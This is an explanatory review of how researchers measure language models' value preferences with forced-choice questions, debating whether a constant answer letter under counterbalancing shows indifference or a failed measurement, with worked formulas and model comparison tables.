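# Telling indecision from non-engagement when a language model answers value questions inconsistently

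## How value questions are put to a model, and what an even split can mean

Large language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text and write replies to what people type, are now used to screen content, grade the work of other models and give advice. Many of these jobs involve choices that no fact can settle, such as whether an exception for one person is unfair to everyone else. Researchers therefore try to find out which way a given model leans, usually by asking it a question with two options many times. On some questions, the answers split evenly. Researchers disagree about what an even split means. The model may be balanced between the two values, or its answers may have nothing to do with them.

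### Asking the question

The standard method is the *forced choice*, in which the model must answer a question by picking one of two given options, usually by a single letter. In an invented example, a team leader has turned down three late requests for leave this month, and a fourth now comes in late from a colleague whose father is in hospital. Option A, which stands for fairness, is to turn it down like the other three. Option B, which stands for mercy, is to approve it because of the circumstances. The prompt ends with an instruction to reply with one letter and nothing else.

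Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, set three conditions for their dilemmas. No law, safety rule or contract may require either option, because the question would then test knowledge of the rule. The person in the story must have the authority to decide, so that the model cannot answer that the decision belongs to someone else. The two options must also match in length and framing. The 18 dilemmas oppose pairs such as consistency and mercy, loyalty and fairness, or candour and care. These labels describe the contrasts the researchers intended, and nobody has validated the set as a psychological scale.

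A value question doesn't need a story. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) show the model two short descriptions of states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They ask which one it would prefer and end the prompt with "Please respond with only 'A' or 'B'".

A single reply is weak evidence, because a model's output is partly random and the same question in a new conversation may get the other letter. Researchers therefore collect many *draws*. Each draw is one answer to one question, given with no memory of earlier answers. Mazeika and colleagues run each prompt ten times in most of their experiments, at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). Won and colleagues take 40 draws per dilemma.

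Then they count. Call the value behind one option v1, here fairness, and the other v2, here mercy. The *choice rate* is the share of draws that pick the first value:

P(v1) = (draws that pick v1) / (all valid draws)

A rate of 1 means the model chose fairness every time, 0 means it chose mercy every time, and 0.50 is an even split. Won and colleagues count a reply as valid only if it begins with A or B. Their earlier rule accepted either letter anywhere in the text, so it counted refusals such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B" as choices.

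### Why the options change places

If option A always represented fairness and option B always represented mercy, a model that answered B to every question would have a P(v1) of 0 and would look firmly committed to mercy.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, reviews research on models' tendency to favor an option because of its letter or position. The size of the effect is well established. One pair of researchers found that performance dropped by 13 to 75 percent when they reordered the options. Researchers disagree about the direction of the effect, which varies from model to model, so no single correction fits all models. Telling the model that the order is random does not remove the effect. *GYROval* identifies swapping the options as the only remedy that works for a researcher who sees only the text of the replies.

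*Counterbalancing* is the systematic form of that swap. It means showing each option under each label, and in each place, equally often. In half of the draws fairness is option A, in the other half it is option B. Pooling the answers from both orders into one choice rate is *order averaging*, and with equal numbers of draws in each order it amounts to

P(v1) = ½ × [share of A when v1 is A + share of B when v1 is B]

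A bias toward B now lowers the share of answers favoring fairness in the first half of the draws and raises it in the second. A model that always answers B therefore scores 0.50 and no longer appears committed to mercy.

### Four respondents

Respondents that behave very differently can get similar scores. For example, four imaginary respondents could each answer the leave request 20 times in each order. The first picks one of the two options at random each time. The second always answers B. The third leans 60 to 40 toward fairness. The fourth adopts one of two perspectives at each draw, with equal chances, and answers firmly from it. One perspective always favours fairness and the other always favours mercy. The table shows the average count of each letter for each respondent; actual counts would vary.

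| Respondent | A = fairness, B = mercy | A = mercy, B = fairness | Draws for fairness | P(v1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Picks at random | 10 A, 10 B | 10 A, 10 B | 20 of 40 | 0.50 |
| 2. Always answers B | 0 A, 20 B | 0 A, 20 B | 20 of 40 | 0.50 |
| 3. Leans 60 to 40 | 12 A, 8 B | 8 A, 12 B | 24 of 40 | 0.60 |
| 4. Two firm perspectives | 10 A, 10 B | 10 A, 10 B | 20 of 40 | 0.50 |

Respondents 1, 2 and 4 have the same choice rate, so a researcher who keeps only the last column cannot tell them apart. A concentration index, a common summary of how far a model's choice rates are from an even split, does not distinguish them either.

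The answer letters recover some of the information lost in the average. Respondent 2 answered B on all 40 draws, which a random picker would do about once in a trillion attempts. This pattern is a *letter lock*, in which the respondent gives the same letter whichever option it labels. (Won and colleagues call this "position-lock".) If B always comes second on the page, we can't tell from the letters alone whether the respondent is drawn to the letter B or to the second position.

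Respondents 1 and 4, however, have identical rows, and more draws will not tell them apart. Each draw from respondent 4 is fairness or mercy with equal probability, like a coin toss, and is independent of earlier draws, so the order of the answers gives no further information. Only other questions could reveal the two perspectives. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, proposed this kind of respondent as a description of real models, and they look for it by comparing 50 items pair by pair. They claim only that a model's choices look *as if* they came from several orderings, not that the model has a particular mechanism.

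Respondent 3 is easy to recognise in the table but much harder to recognise in practice. Its most frequent letter changes from A to B when the labels swap, as it should if the answers follow the content. But a fair coin gives 24 or more heads in 40 tosses about one time in seven, so at this sample size a mild lean and an even split can be mistaken for each other. A respondent of the fourth kind that adopted the fairness perspective in 60 percent of draws would also produce exactly the results in row 3.

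Rows 1 and 2 follow a general rule. If a model answers A with a fixed probability *a*, whatever the options say, its choice rate averaged over the two option orders is ½ × [*a* + (1 − *a*)], which is ½ for every value of *a*. The rate is therefore 0.50 whether the model picks A or B at random, always answers B, or answers A 70% of the time.

Real models produce such rows. On one dilemma with fairness as its first value, Won and colleagues took 20 draws in each order from two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 draws. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed and scored 0.93 for fairness. Small models can also produce this pattern across a whole test. *Geometry of Values* (2026) reports that two small versions of Llama, an openly downloadable model family, chose each of two opposed values about half the time while picking the first-listed option in most cases.

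### Kinds of indecision

A split answer does not by itself show that a respondent has no values, because some of the inconsistency may come from the topic. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) treated consistency as a necessary condition for having a value, and measured it by asking for the same opinion in different wordings, formats and languages. Large models were fairly consistent. Models further trained as chat assistants were less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights, and so were the human participants.

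*Indecision* here means that a model takes in both options and does not settle on one. The term covers three conditions that people don't distinguish in everyday speech.

*Indifference* means that the options have equal value, as two tins of the same soup do for a shopper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* lists it as one of two basic relations of comparison, the other being "better". An indifferent shopper still takes one of the tins. Sunstein, in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*, uses a distinction from the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, that people *choose* when they have reasons for one option over the other and *pick* when they are indifferent. A small improvement to one option, such as ten cents off one of the tins, should be enough to end the indifference.

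*Ambivalence* means that strong considerations pull both ways. *Beyond the bipolar* (Souders and Yu, 2025) gives the example of an excellent meal that arrives 45 minutes late. The customer might rate satisfaction with the food at 9 out of 10 and dissatisfaction with the delivery at 8, but a single scale from bad to good would combine the two into a score near the middle. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) reports an experiment in which 45 people gave robots and staplers similar ratings on a scale from negative to positive, but said they felt far more torn about robots. P(v1) is the same kind of scale, with a midpoint of 0.50.

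*Incommensurability* is the least familiar of the three. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career, say one with a little more pay, would be better than the musical one. To most people it does not seem better, so proponents of incommensurability conclude that the original two careers were not equal. Some philosophers reject that conclusion and hold that the comparison is only vague, or that one career is better and the person doesn't know enough to tell. On any of these views, a small improvement need not settle the choice, whereas it would if the person were indifferent.

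These terms can overlap. Ambivalence describes the conflicting pulls on a respondent, while indifference and incommensurability describe how the options compare once everything is considered, so a person could be torn and still find two options exactly equal. Usage also varies. The philosophical paper *Hard Choices Made Harder* uses "ambivalent" for a person who neither prefers one of two careers nor is indifferent between them, which is closer to incommensurability as defined here. Indecision may also be temporary, because a person who cannot rank two things sometimes just needs to think longer.

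### When the content makes no difference

The umbrella term does not cover *non-engagement*, in which the answer does not depend on what the options say. Won and colleagues compare it to a student who ticks the first option on every exam paper without reading the question. If half of the papers list the options in reverse order, the student's answers split exactly 50-50, and the examiner may mistake that for a balanced view.

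Non-engagement means that a model's answers stay the same when the content of the options changes. The term describes only inputs and outputs, not what happens inside the model. "Not reading" is a handy shorthand for this, but it isn't literally accurate, because the model processes the words of both options whichever letter it gives.

Given this definition, the table is less informative than it seemed, because each row has more than one possible explanation. Row 1 could come from a shopper who finds the two tins equal, or from a coin toss. Row 2 could come from the student who does not read, or from one who reads every word, finds the options equal, and habitually settles ties with B. No number of further draws on the same dilemma will separate these cases, because they differ only in what would happen if the options were different.

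Researchers interpret such answers in four ways. Mazeika and colleagues hold that a model that chooses the same letter in both orders is expressing indifference in a format that allows no tie, so averaging over the orders correctly gives 0.50. Won and colleagues regard the constant letter as a failed measurement, so the resulting 0.50 gives no information about the model's values. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, argues that each answer combines a stance, meaning a leaning between the two options, with a response bias toward some letter, word or position, and that a good design can estimate both. Chawla and colleagues hold that a model's choices are better described by several firm orderings, and that each sampled answer follows one of them, so the model has no single preference to be undecided about. The four views differ on whether the content of the options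 still affects the answers when they split evenly and, if it does, whether it acts through one leaning or several.

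## The view that a constant letter expresses indifference

Mazeika and colleagues interpret a model's constant letter as a habit for breaking ties, like that of a shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical tins. A model that values two options equally might pick a letter at random each time, or it might always give the same one. On this view both patterns express indifference, and order averaging is right to score them as ties.

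This view would explain why a model can give a constant letter on one pair of options and follow the content on the next, since only some pairs are ties. It would also explain why two models can settle on opposite letters, since a tie-breaking habit is arbitrary. Researchers would not need to change their method, because the averaging they introduced to cancel letter bias would also identify the ties.

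### How a tie enters the utility model

Mazeika and colleagues want to know whether one scale of value can account for a model's choices among hundreds of outcomes. They estimate that scale with a *random utility model*, which assumes that the value of each outcome varies somewhat from one comparison to the next and that the respondent picks whichever outcome has the higher value at the time. In the Thurstonian version, which they chose, the value of an outcome *o* follows a bell curve:

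U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o))

Here μ(o) is the outcome's average utility and σ²(o) is its variance, a measure of how much the value fluctuates. The probability that the respondent picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

The function Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the two means differ by 0.5 and both variances are 1, the fraction is about 0.35 and the respondent picks x 64% of the time. The fitting program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the choice rates.

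Φ equals 0.50 only at zero, so a choice rate of exactly 0.50 pulls the two fitted means together. The formula has no term for the answer letter, so random answers and constant letters both count as ties in the fit.

Without averaging over both orders, constant letters can seriously worsen the fit. For example, a model might answer A to every comparison among a car, a horse and a kayak. A researcher who uses one order per pair might list the car first against the horse, the horse first against the kayak, and the kayak first against the car. In the results, the car would beat the horse, the horse would beat the kayak and the kayak would beat the car. No set of means can reproduce that cycle. If the researcher averages both orders, all three pairs score 0.50 and three equal means fit perfectly.

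The main experiments use 500 outcomes, or 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues query 8,965 of them, with ten draws in each order, for about 179,000 answers per model. After a random start, their program mostly selects pairs whose estimated means are already close, because those comparisons are the most informative. If constant letters are most common on near-ties, this procedure will collect many of them, and how researchers score them will matter a great deal. The team tests the result on randomly chosen pairs held out of the fitting.

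### Larger models and favourite letters

To support the indifference reading, Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rarer as models grow. They measure average confidence, which is the share of draws that went to the more popular option in each pair, averaged over all pairs. It rises with model size and reaches 90.3% for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. A simulated respondent that picks letters at random scores 58.7%, because 20 random picks usually don't split exactly 10 to 10. One that always answered A would score 50%. Random picks, weak preferences and constant letters all lower average confidence, so it only indirectly measures how often a model repeats a letter.

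The trend may also arise because larger models have sharper preferences and therefore fewer ties, or because they are better at letting the content of a short prompt determine the answer. The second explanation is more plausible for the smallest models. One outcome on the list is receiving a kayak, and another is an asteroid causing global devastation. If a small model answered A to that pair in both orders, the indifference reading would imply that it valued the two equally. Defenders of the view could restrict it to capable models, but they would then need a way to tell a capable model's tie from a weak model's failure. Won and colleagues still found constant letters in models from 2026, so progress since 2024 has not removed the pattern.

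The direction of the habit is another argument for this view. Mazeika and colleagues examined the pairs on which a model's confidence was below 70%, meaning that neither option won 14 of the 20 draws. On these pairs GPT-4o often favoured the letter A and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B, each across unrelated topics. A model would lean this way if it broke ties by a fixed convention rather than at random.

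A letter bias that has nothing to do with ties would produce the same lean, and the way the researchers selected these pairs makes it hard to distinguish from a habit of breaking ties by letter. The sample keeps pairs where the letter dominates, because the averaged rate is then close to 0.50, and drops pairs where the model's answers follow the content, because its confidence is then high. The lean therefore shows that the letter drives many of the low-confidence answers, but not why. The appendix calls the habit a "learned strategy" but includes no training experiment to show how or why a model learned it.

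### Does better prediction show indifference?

The main statistical argument compares utilities fitted with and without order averaging. Mazeika and colleagues found that averaging markedly improved accuracy on held-out pairs across a wide range of models. They call this strong evidence that models use a constant letter to signal neutrality, because treating the constant letter as a 50–50 preference makes the models' other choices easier to predict.

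A simple calculation shows why the improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model answers A on a share λ of draws, whatever the options say. On the remaining draws it picks option x with probability *p*. Its choice rates for x are

- when x is option A: λ + (1 − λ)p
- when x is option B: (1 − λ)p
- averaged over both orders: ½ + (1 − λ)(p − ½)

The averaged rate is always on the same side of one half as *p*, unless λ is 1. Suppose a model answers A regardless of content on half of its draws and picks x 90% of the time on the rest. It picks x 95% of the time when x is option A and 45% of the time when x is option B. A researcher who saw only the second order would record a slight preference for y, but the average, 70%, correctly shows a preference for x. Averaging makes this model's choices easier to predict, even though the model was never indifferent between the options. Almost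 any letter habit that ignores content would produce the same improvement.

The result also depends on what the fitted utilities had to predict. To calculate accuracy, Mazeika and colleagues turn each held-out choice rate into a winner and count how often the utilities predict it. They do not say in their appendix on order effects whether they averaged the held-out answers across the two orders in both arms of the comparison. If they did, the utilities fitted to a single order had to predict averaged answers, which put them at a disadvantage. If they averaged in only one arm, the utilities in the other arm had to predict answers that depended partly on the letter, using a formula with no term for letters. In either case, averaging could improve accuracy even if the model was not indifferent.

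This kind of scoring also cannot test the disputed pairs. A model that answers A on all 20 draws has a choice rate of exactly 0.50, so neither option wins.

A more direct test would fit utilities twice, once scoring constant-letter pairs as ties and once leaving them out. If scoring them as ties predicted other choices better, the pairs would carry some information about equal value. Researchers could also estimate utilities from the remaining pairs and check whether the options in constant-letter pairs have unusually similar utilities. Neither comparison appears in the appendix. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a 2026 study, comes close to the second, finding that position bias was concentrated where two options were close in utility. The indifference view predicts this, but a general pull toward one position would also have the most effect on such pairs.

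In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues respond to the worry that order effects contaminate the data. They argue that what matters is whether the fitted utilities are accurate after averaging. Utilities fitted to the random respondent predict 50.3% of held-out choices, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's choices as a whole are not noise. But a model can have orderly preferences over most pairs and still fail to engage with some pairs, which would barely change the overall accuracy.

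### The car and the money

The best evidence for the indifference view is a single example in which Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it preferred a sum of money or a car. They varied the sum and presented the options in both orders.

| Sum offered | Answer when money is A and car is B | Answer when car is A and money is B | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B | A | The car, both times |
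| $3,000 | A | A | Whichever is option A |
| $10,000 | A | B | The money, both times |

At $3,000, GPT-4o's answers look like those of the student who ticks the first box without reading. The other two rows make that explanation much less likely, because a model that ignored the options would have answered A in every row, while GPT-4o's answers follow the content when the sum is clearly lower or higher. If the car is worth between $1,000 and $10,000 to the model, some sum in that range should be worth about as much as the car. The constant letter appears in that range, as the indifference view predicts.

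The example does not show that $3,000 and the car are exactly equal for GPT-4o. Suppose the model valued the car at $5,000 and had a pull toward A strong enough to outweigh any difference of less than $3,000. It would give all six answers in the table even though it preferred the car to $3,000, and order averaging would wrongly show a tie.

The steps between the sums are also large. An indifferent respondent should switch after a small improvement, such as an extra $100, but the example more than triples the money in one direction and cuts it by two thirds in the other. Incommensurable options could produce the same table, since a large enough change can settle a choice that a small one cannot. Varying the stakes in finer steps could help distinguish indifference from incommensurability.

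It is also a single example, which Mazeika and colleagues present as an illustration without reporting how many constant-letter pairs behave the same way. Money is convenient because everyone agrees that $10,000 is better than $3,000. A choice between fairness and mercy has no such scale, so a researcher would have to change the story, for instance by making the colleague's reason for leave more or less urgent.

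### The comparison with people

In an online discussion of the paper, some readers objected that a person might reject the premise of such a question and then choose an arbitrary option because the format required one. The authors replied that forced choices are common in behavioural economics and related fields. They argued that an indifferent person must also pick something, and that random utility models correctly record the result as indifference.

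The reply shows that 0.50 is the right score for an indifferent respondent, but not that every respondent with that score is indifferent. We usually have other reasons to believe that a shopper knows what is in the tins. For a language model, we need evidence that its answers depend on the content of the options, as in the car example, where changing the options changes the answer.

A critic in the same discussion accepted that the format is standard but raised an objection that economists often face, that answers to such questions may reveal only what people say when asked, not what they would do in a real situation with more context. The authors answered that values over hypothetical situations are still worth studying, and that the utilities they measured were stable when they rephrased the comparisons. But this stability is in the averaged utilities, and a habit of choosing one letter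 could vary between phrasings and still cancel out within each.

### Later uses and tests of the method

The original experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since continued to use the method, with changes that affect what a score of 0.50 can mean. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour, shows each pair in both orders and gives each option half a vote whenever a reply contains no usable choice. A refusal therefore enters the fit as a tie, as do random answers and constant letters. This goes further than the original argument, which concerned models that did answer.

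*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler Thurstonian formula in which every item has the same variance. It randomises the order of the two items and uses the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. Randomising prevents a letter bias from consistently favouring the same items, but if a pair appears in only one order, a model that always favours the same letter can be counted as strongly preferring whichever item had that letter. The paper states that its error estimates do not correct for order effects.

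There is also evidence against the assumption of a single scale. In nearly all of their tests, Chawla and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every item, even when they held the prompt and the order fixed.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a study of cultural preferences in language models, tested whether the forced choice had produced one of the most striking results in the original paper. Mazeika and colleagues had used curves fitted to GPT-4o's utilities to estimate that the model would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The later study asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries, in every pairing and in both directions, and repeated the trials three times. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the model chose "No preference" in every comparison. On a four-point scale without a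 midpoint, its average ratings again ranked some countries above others.

This partly supports the indifference view, because it shows that a forced choice can hide a tie that the model will report when the format allows one. But it casts doubt on the claim that averaging recovers such ties. The researchers presented each pair in both directions and averaged the ratings, so if GPT-4o had only been breaking ties with a constant habit, the countries should have received equal average ratings on the four-point scale too. The experiment averaged ratings on a scale instead of fitting utilities to single letters, so it is not an exact replication. GPT-4o may also have learned to answer "No preference" whenever someone asks it to rank the lives of different nationalities, whatever leaning its forced answers reflect.

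## The view that a constant letter is a failed measurement

Won and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same pattern. They compare a model with a letter lock to the student who ticks boxes without reading the question. The model may have a firm preference, a weak one or none, and we can't tell which from its answers.

This view makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a choice rate near 0.50 cannot by itself distinguish a locked model from a balanced one, as the example of the four imaginary respondents showed. The second is that a letter lock is not a valid measurement of a model's values. The numbers alone cannot settle the second claim, because a model that breaks ties by letter would produce the same results.

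### Even splits in survey answers

Doubts about even splits are older than the current dispute. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions to 43 models. The questions came from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks households about matters such as sex, income and health insurance. Instead of collecting draws, the researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer letter. They measured the pull toward the letter A as

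A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where k is the number of options and P(A) is the probability of the letter A, averaged over the possible orders of the options. On a question with two options, an unbiased model scores 0 and a model that always answers A scores 0.5.

Every model was substantially biased towards answering "A", and many of the smaller ones gave the same letter almost every time. The researchers suspected that this was because "A" often begins English sentences. When they relabelled option B as "I", which begins sentences even more often, small models favoured "I" instead.

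They then averaged each model's answers over the orders and measured how evenly the result was spread, using normalised entropy:

H = −(1 / log k) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the averaged probability of option i. H is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. For base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, H was close to 1 on every question and at every model size. The American population's answers are far less uniform. They split almost evenly on sex, but most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year.

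Models trained further as assistants varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

These results matter for the indifference view because the questions are about facts. Nobody has to weigh two values to report whether they have health insurance, so a tie between values is a poor explanation for the even splits. The results also undermined a popular way of comparing models with people. Earlier studies had reported that base models best matched the opinions of groups such as moderates and people on lower incomes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that those groups' answers were the closest to uniform, so almost any model with evenly spread answers would appear to agree with them.

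Recent models' answers are far from the near-constant letters of 2023. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight frontier models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and reordered the options on every run. On questions with five options, the models chose each position between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, where 20% would mean no bias. On two-option questions, the most uneven split was 65 to 35, from a Llama model. These figures pool many scenarios, so opposite position biases on different scenarios could cancel out. The models also gave a short rationale with each answer, which a single-letter format doesn't allow.

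Near-uniform answers are also no longer typical. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) assigned a model various personas and asked it opinion questions 50 times each. In 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, the model gave the same answer every time. A letter lock could also produce this repetition, which is why the order of the options matters.

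Researchers in 2023 exposed the bias by comparing answers before and after they randomised the order. Won and colleagues argue that randomising now hides it, because researchers routinely publish only the average.

### Nine models and a concentration index

In July 2026, Won and colleagues tested nine models from five companies on their 18 Korean-language dilemmas about ordinary value conflicts at work. They drew 40 answers per dilemma from each model, half in each order, for a total of 720 answers per model.

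Their concentration index, which they call "extremity", is

C = (1/n) × Σ |Pᵢ(v1) − 0.5| × 2

Pᵢ(v1) is the choice rate on dilemma i and n is the number of dilemmas. If a model picks fairness in 36 of 40 draws, its choice rate is 0.90 and the dilemma scores 0.80. Picking mercy in 36 draws also scores 0.80, because the index doesn't depend on which value the model favors. An even split of 20 to 20 scores 0.

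The researchers also recorded which letter the model gave most often in each order. If the letter was the same in both, they counted the dilemma as locked. This is a looser standard than requiring the same letter on all 40 draws.

| Model | Company | Concentration index | Locked dilemmas, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.34 | 11 |
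| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.95 | 0 |

DeepSeek's model answered B on 95% of its draws, and its most frequent letter never changed when the options swapped places. Someone who saw only the index would conclude that the model has almost no leanings on these questions and that Opus has mild ones, but the letters suggest another explanation. An auditor who took just one draw per dilemma would make the opposite mistake and record definite choices.

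DeepSeek's score is even lower than coin-tossing would produce. Forty tosses of a fair coin rarely split exactly 20 to 20, so a respondent that picked at random would score about 0.13 on average. A respondent that answered B 95% of the time regardless of the options would score about 0.05, because its answers in the two orders cancel almost perfectly. The index therefore rates a respondent that nearly always gives the same letter as more neutral than one that picks at random.

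### Why the correlation proves little

Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas and the concentration index have a correlation of −0.986, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Won and colleagues say this is mostly a consequence of how they defined the two quantities, and simple algebra shows why. The correlation is therefore not strong evidence that locks cause low scores.

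For one dilemma, let *a* be the share of A answers when v1 is option A, and *b* the share of A answers when v1 is option B. The choice rate is then

P(v1) = ½ × [a + (1 − b)]

and the dilemma's score on the index simplifies to

|P(v1) − 0.5| × 2 = |a − b|

The score is how much the share of A answers changes when the options swap places. On a locked dilemma, *a* and *b* are both above one half or both below it. With 20 draws in each order, they can differ by at most 0.45, which happens when the model gives the same letter 20 times in one order and 11 times in the other. A dilemma that is not locked can score up to 1. Locked dilemmas therefore lower the highest possible index. With 11 of them, Opus could not have scored above 0.66, even if it had scored 1 on each of the other seven.

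The correlation was −0.966 when the researchers left out DeepSeek, the most extreme model, and −0.991 when they left out the four Anthropic models. They take this stability as a sign that the relationship is a property of the index rather than a result of their choice of models.

The definitions don't fix the correlation's exact value, though, because dilemmas without a lock could also have scored close to 0 and weakened it. The correlation was so strong because most of the models chose firmly wherever their answers followed the content.

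### The locked dilemmas and the others

Both Opus and Sonnet scored much lower on their locked dilemmas than on the rest. Opus scored 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven. Sonnet scored 0.09 on nine locked dilemmas and 0.87 on the other nine. Sonnet's overall score of 0.48 is therefore an average of nine dilemmas with almost no measured leaning and nine with a very strong one, and does not indicate moderate leanings throughout.

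Sorting dilemmas by whether the letter changed also creates part of this gap, because it always puts lower scores in the locked group. But if a respondent answered by coin toss, the same sorting would produce averages of only about 0.06 for the locked dilemmas and about 0.21 for those where the majority letter changed. Chance and sorting alone could not plausibly produce 0.62 or 0.87. On these dilemmas, both models had leanings that the overall index understated.

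The locks do not explain every low score. Opus scored 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where it had no lock, while Haiku, a smaller model, scored 0.82 on the 17 where it had none. The two sets of dilemmas differ, but Opus may really be less decided than Haiku.

Opus's answers on the locked dilemmas were not entirely independent of the content either. If a fixed pull toward one letter were the only influence, the average score would be at most about 0.12. Opus's average was slightly higher, at 0.17, which hints that the options still affected its answers on some of these dilemmas without changing the most frequent letter.

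### Disagreements that a letter lock cannot create

Won and colleagues argue that forced choices can still reveal a *direction flip*, where two models fall on opposite sides of 0.50 by a clear margin, because this kind of result is largely safe from the problem. If one model chooses fairness in 90% of draws and another in 20%, a letter lock cannot be the reason, since it pulls choice rates toward 0.50 but not past it. If the second model instead chose fairness in 55% of draws, it might have a weaker preference for fairness, or a lock might be hiding a strong preference in either direction.

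The researchers added up the differences in choice rate between two models over all 18 dilemmas and calculated the share that came from direction flips. For Grok-3, flips accounted for between 73% and 88% of its distance from each of five other models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Haiku and Fable 5). To avoid counting small accidental differences, they also required both models' choice rates to be more than 0.1 away from 0.50. Grok-3 still disagreed with GPT-5.5 on ten of the 18 dilemmas and with Haiku on eight.

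A margin of 0.1 is lenient, since at 40 draws the 95% margin of error around an even split is about 0.16. With 0.16 as the required margin, Grok-3's shares ranged from 62% to 88%. The exact shares are also uncertain because there are few dilemmas. For Grok-3 and Fable 5, the estimate is 73%, but the interval around it runs from 38% to 92%. The data support the claim that Grok-3 often leans the other way, but they don't show precisely how much of the distance this accounts for.

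Without this check, the average distance between DeepSeek's model and the others, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.47, would normally suggest considerable disagreement. None of that distance came from direction flips. Opus and Sonnet, which are related models, were on opposite sides of 0.50 on seven dilemmas, but only two of these still counted as disagreements under the 0.1 margin.

Won and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these results. They wrote the 18 dilemmas themselves, and a different set could change the shares. They chose the nine models for convenience and used different software to reach different companies' models. A low score may therefore partly reflect the *access configuration*, meaning the client, system prompt and reasoning setting used to question a model. They also do not claim that any of their figures is a model's true value. They consider answers that follow the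 content a valid reading under the test's conditions, and accept that other conditions might give a different one.

### Response bias on a scale with a midpoint

Research on personality tests gives the failed-measurement view some independent support. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The questionnaire includes opposing statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second.

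People mostly answered this way. Across the human sample, average agreement with the worried statements correlated at −0.82 with average agreement with the calm ones. Across the models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Meyer and colleagues attributed 81 to 90% of the variation between models to response bias, depending on the trait, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement.

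These answers are harder to explain as ties than a constant letter is. Unlike a forced choice, the personality questionnaire has a midpoint that a neutral model could have chosen. Yet many models leaned toward the same end of the scale on opposite statements. Models can apparently favor one end regardless of content, even when they don't have to break a tie.

The evidence is less direct for the models in the dispute. Most of the 56 models were openly downloadable, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models showed less bias, but still some. The models also rated statements about themselves, which is a different task from choosing between fairness and mercy.

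### Could the locked dilemmas be ties?

Defenders of the indifference view can accept all of Won and colleagues' numbers and still reject their interpretation. Opus repeated a letter on 11 dilemmas and followed the content on seven. In the car example, GPT-4o repeated a letter for one sum of money and followed the content for the others. A model that breaks ties by letter would produce this mixture, with the locked dilemmas as the ties. Ties are likely in this design because the researchers chose dilemmas in which no law or rule requires either option.

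Research on factual questions gives this objection some support. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 openly downloadable models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded which answers changed when the options were reordered. The changes were concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. Given one question whose answer changed and one whose answer did not, the question with the smaller gap between those probabilities was the one that changed about 85% of the time in a typical test. If the same holds for value questions, locks should be most common where a model's preference is weakest.

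But a weak preference is not necessarily a tie. On a factual question, similar probabilities for two answers suggest that the model is unsure which is correct, which is different from valuing two outcomes equally. Ok and colleagues also found that the changing answers leaned toward letters the model favoured on other questions, which is consistent with a general letter bias deciding close calls.

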